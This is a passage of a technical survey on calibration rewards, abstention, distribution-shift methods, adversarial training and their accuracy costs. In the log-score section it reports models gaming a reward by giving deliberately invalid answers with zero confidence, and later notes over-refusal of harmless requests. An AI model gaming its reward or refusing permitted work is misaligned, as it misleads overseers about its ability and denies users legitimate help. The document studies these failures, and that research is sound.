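Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

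$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one earns −0.09.

To find the best confidence to state, take the average over both outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

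If a model's confidence on each task equals its success rate p, then p² is also its pass^2, the chance that two attempts both succeed. The reward therefore gives extra weight to tasks the model already solves often, as training for pass^k would.

Squaring the gap between q and a matters because penalizing the plain distance can reward a model for overstating its confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% but only 0.40 by stating 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that two earlier training methods likewise don't guarantee that a model scores best by stating its confidence honestly.

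Some scores reward honesty but discourage real attempts. The logarithmic score, which resembles the loss used in pretraining, adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At p = 0.1 this is 0.100 − 0.230 − 0.095, or about −0.23. A model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which earns exactly 0.

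| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, squared gap | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Expected reward, logarithmic | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, deliberate nonsense has a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. The squared gap can cause the same problem if correctness counts for too little. If a right answer earned only 0.5, an honest attempt's expected reward would be p² − 0.5p, which is below the zero earned by nonsense for any p between 0 and 0.5.

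Damani and colleagues tested this with a small guessing game in which the model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model did this almost every time and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% for the squared gap. Accuracy did not collapse on real questions, where it was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the squared gap. The game's instructions explicitly offered the invalid answer, which may have made the model more likely to discover this strategy.

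### What the reward achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required combining two of them. The researchers removed one of these two from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training would include questions the model couldn't answer from the text.

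They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. An error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average. Discrimination (ranking right answers above wrong ones) is scored as before, with 0.5 for guessing.

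| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | |
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
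| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also more than halved the error on the other datasets, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. On those datasets, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse calibrated than the base model.

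The calibration reward had a less clear advantage when models were trained on mathematics. It cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but so did a separate confidence model, which was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 compared with 0.67). On other subjects, the calibration reward did better than the separate model on both measures, but accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The separate model requires training and running a second large network.

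In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model before the reinforcement learning on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analysed the uncertainty of a solution. Discrimination in mathematics rose to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt restored accuracy to 49.8%.

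The calibration reward reduced calibration error more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the model trained for calibration raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113. A developer who needs short replies can skip the analysis and keep most of the reduction in error.

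### Good calibration without discrimination

As the first section noted, a calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
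| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the rest (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The second model has none of the first model's calibration error, but it gives a user no more help in deciding which answers to check. With the third, the user can accept the 50 confident answers, of which 90% are right, and check the others. Damani and colleagues' reward favours the third model, but more than half of the available gain comes from lowering average confidence.

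In one comparison, almost all of the gain came from bringing stated confidence closer to the model's overall accuracy. The model had first been trained only for correctness. Further training then targeted just its analysis and stated confidence, using the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but discrimination between right and wrong answers rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The average squared gap was 0.24, the same as a model with 62% accuracy gets by stating 62% every time (0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24).

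The full method's squared gap was 0.21, only slightly better than that constant would achieve. Its discrimination of 0.69 shows that it learned something about which answers were wrong, but much less than the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests. A developer who sees only the calibration error can't tell whether a model has learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones or gives the same confidence for every answer.

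### Confidence levels the model never tries

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can learn only from confidence values that appear in the rollouts. This may explain the weak result from adding calibration afterwards. After ordinary training, Damani and colleagues' model gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. If no rollout includes a confidence of 40%, GRPO cannot reinforce that value, even where it would earn the highest reward. Damani and colleagues' full method started from the base model, before this pattern had formed.

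Other researchers are changing how the model expresses confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that putting confidence into words has drawbacks and proposes reading a number from the model that training can adjust directly, without waiting for the right value to be sampled. *RL-ARC* (2026) still has the model state its confidence in words, but also uses the confidence it expresses while reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from a single answer to a distribution over several, which would suit a doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses.

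All these methods work through training, so they need no ensemble or special last layer, but they require a way to check answers during training. The confidence they produce is only as reliable as that check.

### Fewer answers, and less reliable confidence elsewhere

Acting on uncertainty means answering fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. This involved no training, but it shows the trade-off in strong models. The percentages below follow from their published scores, to within about a point:

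| | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

GPT-5's right answers fell by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, and most people who act on answers without checking them would accept it. All four models would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

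A model that states its confidence lets its users decide how sure it must be before they rely on an answer. A hospital can ignore answers below 95% confidence, while a quiz app can show every answer. Training with one fixed reward for abstaining builds a single threshold into the model. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, training with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining left calibration error on HotpotQA at 0.31, because the model had learned only to judge whether its confidence was above or below 50%.

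Such thresholds work only if a stated confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in use as in training. For the model trained on HotpotQA, calibration error rose from 0.03 on that dataset to an average of 0.21 on the others, where the model was generally overconfident. Suppose it states 80% confidence but is right 59% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the expected score per answer appears to be +0.2 but is −0.64. The model sometimes also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

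A model can also look well calibrated on new data by coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated between 85% and 100% confidence on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because the questions happened to be easy enough for it to get about 90% of them right. A developer should therefore measure both calibration and discrimination on questions from the intended use, including ones the model gets wrong, before choosing a threshold.

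## What does dependability cost in average performance?

A model that abstains when it is unsure gives fewer right answers, and several training methods also lower accuracy on ordinary cases. Group DRO, for example, lowered average accuracy by one to four points but raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by much more. Whether that is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on how often the difficult cases come up.

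### A break-even share

Suppose a method loses *a* points of accuracy on usual cases and gains *g* points on shifted ones. If shifted cases make up a share *s* of everything the model meets in use, its overall accuracy changes by

$$s\,g-(1-s)\,a$$

which is positive when

$$s > \frac{a}{a+g}$$

A method that loses 2 points and gains 18 therefore breaks even when 10% of cases are shifted. The table applies the formula to the results of Sagawa and colleagues, comparing early-stopped group DRO with plain training to convergence, and to the two-feature example of augmentation:

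| | Lost on usual cases | Gained on shifted cases | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 4.1 | 26.0 | 14% |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 3.0 | 47.2 | 6% |
| Group DRO, MultiNLI | 1.1 | 12.0 | 8% |
| Two features, spurious one randomised in half the examples | 6.0 | 59.6 | 9% |
| Two features, spurious one randomised in all examples | 14.6 | 75.1 | 16% |

In the group DRO rows, the shifted cases are extra cases from the worst-served group, on top of the few in the usual mix. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so a further 14% would be a large change. The break-even share also depends on the baseline. It rises from 14% to 23% if we use the higher worst-group accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for plain training on Waterbirds and keep the other figures the same.

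The last two rows show why a developer should also weigh the gains and losses of each step separately. Randomising all the examples instead of half loses another 8.6 points on usual cases and gains 15.5 on shifted ones, so this step improves the average only when more than 36% of cases are shifted. Randomising half the examples is the best of the three options when between 9% and 36% of cases are shifted.

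Some methods have no break-even share because they improve accuracy on both kinds of case. Averaging a fine-tuned CLIP model's weights with the original weights did this, and NoisyAgent slightly improved results on clean tasks as well as noisy ones.

The formula assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on a shifted case costs *c* times as much as one on a usual case, the break-even share becomes

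$$\frac{a}{a+c\,g}$$

Suppose the spurious feature is the use of capitals in support tickets, and the new office's customers run hospitals, so misjudging one of their tickets does five times as much harm as misjudging one from the old office. Randomising the feature in all examples is then worthwhile once 3.7% of tickets come from the new office, compared with 16% when errors at both offices are equally harmful. If errors at the old office are five times as harmful, the share rises to 49%. A rough estimate of the harm errors do can therefore matter more than a precise measurement of accuracy.

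A developer can estimate *s* by checking a random sample of recent cases. If the true share is 14%, a sample of 200 cases will usually give an estimate between 9% and 19%, so the developer needs a larger sample when *s* is close to the break-even share. The calculation gives errors the same weight no matter who suffers them. A group that makes up 1% of cases will rarely justify a loss of accuracy for everyone else, but a company may still have a duty to serve that group properly.

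### Training on the worst small change

The clearest arguments about whether robustness must cost accuracy concern adversarial training. Researchers developed this method against deliberate attacks, but it is also the extreme form of data augmentation. Instead of altering each example at random, it looks for the small alteration that does the most damage and trains on that:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

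Here δ is the change to the input, and ε is the most that any single number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, may change. If three possible alterations of a photograph give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, random augmentation trains on an average loss of 0.67, while adversarial training uses the largest, 1.5. Group DRO also minimises a worst case, but over groups of examples rather than altered versions of each example.

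Finding the exact worst change is usually too hard, so the algorithm approximates it. It works out how each pixel affects the loss, adjusts each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this perhaps ten times, keeping the total change within ε. It then updates the model on the altered images.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no model can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the *d* weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

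With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, and a model trained for accuracy will rely on it.

Now suppose every feature can change by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature, but shifting all the weak features by 0.06 in the wrong direction changes each one's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes.

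A model that uses both kinds of feature has to choose between them when they disagree. On ordinary inputs they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right in those cases. On altered inputs they disagree about 95% of the time, and x₁ is right in those cases. A model that follows x₁ in a fifth of the disagreements makes errors on 1% of ordinary inputs (a fifth of 5%) and is right on 19% of altered ones (a fifth of 95%).

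Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can do better. If x₁ is right with probability p and a model's ordinary error rate is at most e, then

$$\text{accuracy on altered inputs} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95, the limits are:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data can't help, because the limit applies even with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Replacing the weak features with x₁ lowers accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by about 95 on altered ones, so it raises overall accuracy once more than about 5% of inputs are altered in this way.

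In the two-feature example, too, a single rule has to serve both usual and shifted cases. If each ticket recorded which office it came from, the model could use both features at the old office and only the true feature at the new one, and it would lose nothing on the usual cases. The tradeoff is unavoidable only when the model can't distinguish usual cases from shifted ones.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes instead that models rely on the causes of what they predict. It argues that causes, unlike shortcuts, stay predictive when the environment changes. This is a sensible rule for choosing features, but a model that drops an informative shortcut still becomes less accurate wherever the shortcut works. In effect, the paper's solution is to judge models by their accuracy under changed conditions rather than where shortcuts work.

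### Are real images like this?

The conflict in the constructed task comes from overlap. Random noise means that an input from one class can look almost exactly like an input from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of four image datasets. For each training image, they found the closest image from a different class, measuring distance by the pixel that differs most (on a scale from 0 to 1):

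| | Usual limit on changes, ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Yang and colleagues left a handful of duplicates and very noisy images out of the last two rows. On CIFAR-10, two images of different classes always differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel. An image changed by less than half that amount, 0.106, is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class would therefore be right on every altered image at the usual limit of 0.031. They conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these tasks.

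The measurement refutes the idea that these datasets resemble the constructed task, but it is weaker evidence that a robust and accurate model is achievable. Any collection of photographs without near-duplicates is well separated in this sense, even if the labels are random, and nobody could predict random labels on new photographs. Constructing the ideal classifier also requires knowing every possible image of each class.

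In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, practice fell far short of the theory. On CIFAR-10, plain training gave 93.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under the worst small changes they could find. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.5% but raised accuracy under those changes to 43.5%. On the training images, the adversarially trained network scored 99.8% ordinarily and 93.5% under the changes, so it was both accurate and robust there but could not carry this over to new images.

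Better regularisation closed part of the gap. On the house numbers, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to one of the robust methods. Ordinary accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2%, and accuracy under the worst changes rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. Plain training with dropout reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gains in ordinary accuracy were at most two points.

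### How more data shrinks the loss

If robust networks fail mainly on new images, more data should help. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasises how much robustness depends on the amount of training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains why robust training can lower accuracy when data is scarce, even if every altered example has the right label.

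A simplified version of their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁. Neither input varies in the original training data, so the model has learned nothing about them. It uses the smallest weights that fit its data, which are 0 and 0.

Now add one example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The model has moved closer to the truth on x₁, where the right weight is 1, and further from it on x₂, where the right weight is 0. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero in use, with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error is

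$$\text{before: } 1^2\times 1 = 1, \qquad \text{after: } 0.5^2\times 1 + 0.5^2\times 10 = 2.75$$

Adding a correct example nearly tripled the error, because the model gave weight to both inputs and the wrong input varies more. Another example, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, would determine both weights and eliminate the error.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces accuracy less as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, since adversarial training in their experiments improved ordinary accuracy when there were few images and reduced it when there were many. These results could both be true. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for small changes to the input, the loss in accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. For changes large enough to alter the right answer, it never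 disappears.

The extra images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Under the worst small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
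| Plain training with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

In a fair comparison, where methods use the same data, adversarial training loses 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy without the unlabelled images and 4.6 points with them. The break-even share falls from 15% to 7%. The paper proves that robust self-training eliminates the loss for linear models without noise, but the neural networks still lost some accuracy.

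Even 7% is far too high for most ordinary uses, since a worst-case change to every pixel almost never happens by accident. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which mostly encounter regular street signs and rarely ones altered to fool them.

Raghunathan and colleagues got a much better result with natural changes, rotating CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their width. A model with plain training scored 94.6% on ordinary images and 0.2% on the worst rotation and shift of each image. On the same two tests, a model trained on the worst of ten random versions of each image scored 95.0% and 73.9%, and one trained on a single random version scored 95.1% and 67.7%. Neither method lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Someone worried about tilted cameras can therefore ignore most of the debate about adversarial training, and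 random augmentation already provides most of the benefit.

### TRADES, a dial between the two aims

Adversarial training uses only altered examples, so the developer can't choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two aims. A model can fail on an altered input in two ways. Either it was already wrong on the original, or it was right and the change pushed the input across the boundary into another class:

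$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{be right}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\underbrace{\max_{x'}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)}_{\text{don't change the answer}}\Big]$$

where x′ is any permitted alteration of x. The second term compares the model's two outputs with each other and ignores the right answer, much like consistency training, so it also works on unlabelled data. The number 1/λ is the dial. If an image has a loss of 0.2 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, the total is 0.7 when 1/λ is 1 and 3.2 when it is 6, so the model then has much more to gain from stability.

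Zhang and colleagues tried ten settings on CIFAR-10. Four of them are below, with the break-even share for each step up from the row above:

| 1/λ | Ordinary accuracy | Under the worst small changes | Break-even share for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 19% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 34% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 59% |

With each step toward robustness, the model loses more performance on ordinary images for the same gain on altered ones, and at the last step the loss is larger than the gain. A developer who knows what share of inputs will be altered should stop when the next step would lower average performance across all inputs.

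How much ordinary accuracy falls also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, raising the robustness setting from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under the worst changes from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop is small because the digits are easier to classify.

These results are all for small image classifiers, and the percentages won't carry over to language models. A pixel can change by 3% without anyone noticing, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character or word, which may change its meaning. Language models can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Output matching in Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped many more disguised harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones. By the same formula, output matching breaks even when about 22% of such borderline requests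 are harmful, or at a lower share if a harmful answer is worse than a needless refusal.

### Does one kind of dependability bring another?

A developer who pays for one kind of dependability might hope to get others free. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on 521 image models. The three tasks came from WILDS: identifying animals from wildlife cameras, detecting tumours in tissue slides, and classifying land use in satellite images. Each model got five scores:

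- accuracy on ordinary test images
- accuracy under natural and artificial shifts, divided by ordinary accuracy
- accuracy under the worst small changes, divided by ordinary accuracy
- calibration
- ability to recognise images that don't belong to the task at all

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded the work and published a summary of it. The summary and the paper describe the same experiments, but readers may mistake them for separate studies that disagree because their emphasis differs. The summary stresses that almost all the training changes improved only one score at a time, while the paper gives more attention to techniques that improved several.

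The techniques differed a lot in how widely they helped:

| | Effect on the five scores |
|---|---|
| Combining several models | Improved all but the recognition of unrelated images |
| Fine-tuning a large pretrained model | Large gains under shift, in calibration and in recognising unrelated images |
| Random augmentation | The best models gained on nearly every score, most of all in calibration |
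| Adjusting confidence after training | Improved calibration only |
| Adversarial training | Large gains under the worst small changes only |
| Group DRO, CORAL and IRM | Little consistent effect on any score |

On average across the three tasks, combining models raised the mean of the five scores by 0.12, and pretraining and random augmentation each raised it by about 0.08. On the wildlife photographs, adversarial training always lowered both ordinary accuracy and robustness to natural shifts, so resistance to the worst small changes to an image is evidently a poor substitute for testing a model on photographs from new cameras.

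CSET's summary is less favourable to augmentation than the paper and reports no clear improvement in calibration. The paper's larger gains are for the best augmented models, which may explain the difference. Corso and colleagues compared the best model in each group with the best plainly trained one. This probably overstates the benefit of several techniques, because a group with more models had more chances to include an exceptional one. Each of their combined models was also the best of 50 random combinations, although they chose it by ordinary accuracy and not by the five scores.

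Corso and colleagues also report that the five scores were almost unrelated, with one score usually explaining less than 20% of the variance in another. They subtracted each group's average before computing this, so the result describes models trained in similar ways. A plainly trained model that is more robust than another isn't necessarily better calibrated. Switching to a different technique can still improve several scores together, as pretraining did. Calibration and robustness to natural shifts did tend to rise together on all three tasks, mostly among the fine-tuned models.

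Improving one kind of dependability can also harm another. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research suggesting that adversarial training makes accuracy much more unequal between groups of data. Training language models to resist user pressure has sometimes made them less responsive to evidence.

Corso and colleagues' models are all image classifiers from 2023 or earlier. Rabanser and colleagues' scores for current agents are consistent with their results, but the scores compare finished products, so they can't isolate the effect of any one training method. Repeating Corso and colleagues' study on language models, changing one part of the training at a time and measuring all the scores after each change, would answer the question much better.

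### Compute, data and labels

Training for dependability can take much longer, as well as reduce accuracy. Corso and colleagues' adversarial training, which used ten steps to find each worst change, took about ten times as long as plain training. For a foundation model, the added time depends on the stage at which a developer does this. A tenfold increase would turn Olmo 3's 47 days of base-model training into more than 15 months, but its nine days of later training into only three months. Zhang and colleagues cite faster algorithms that need almost no more computation than plain training, so the increase need not be tenfold.

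Group DRO and weight averaging add very little computation. Combining several models takes little computation to set up if the models already exist, but a lot to run. Suppose training a model takes 1 unit of computation and running it takes 3 units a year. Adversarial training that takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training adds 9 units once. Using five models instead of one adds 4 units for training and 12 units a year for running, so it adds more in total by the end of the first year. Longer replies, such as those in which a model analyses its uncertainty, also increase the computation needed to run a model.

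The main burden of group DRO is labelling. If each image took ten seconds to label, the 4,795 Waterbirds images would take about 13 hours and the 162,770 CelebA images about 450 hours. The 119 labelled images that were enough for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds would take about 20 minutes. Robust self-training needs no extra labels, but it uses 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. A developer can easily collect that many ordinary photographs, but may not be able to find half a million more tissue slides.
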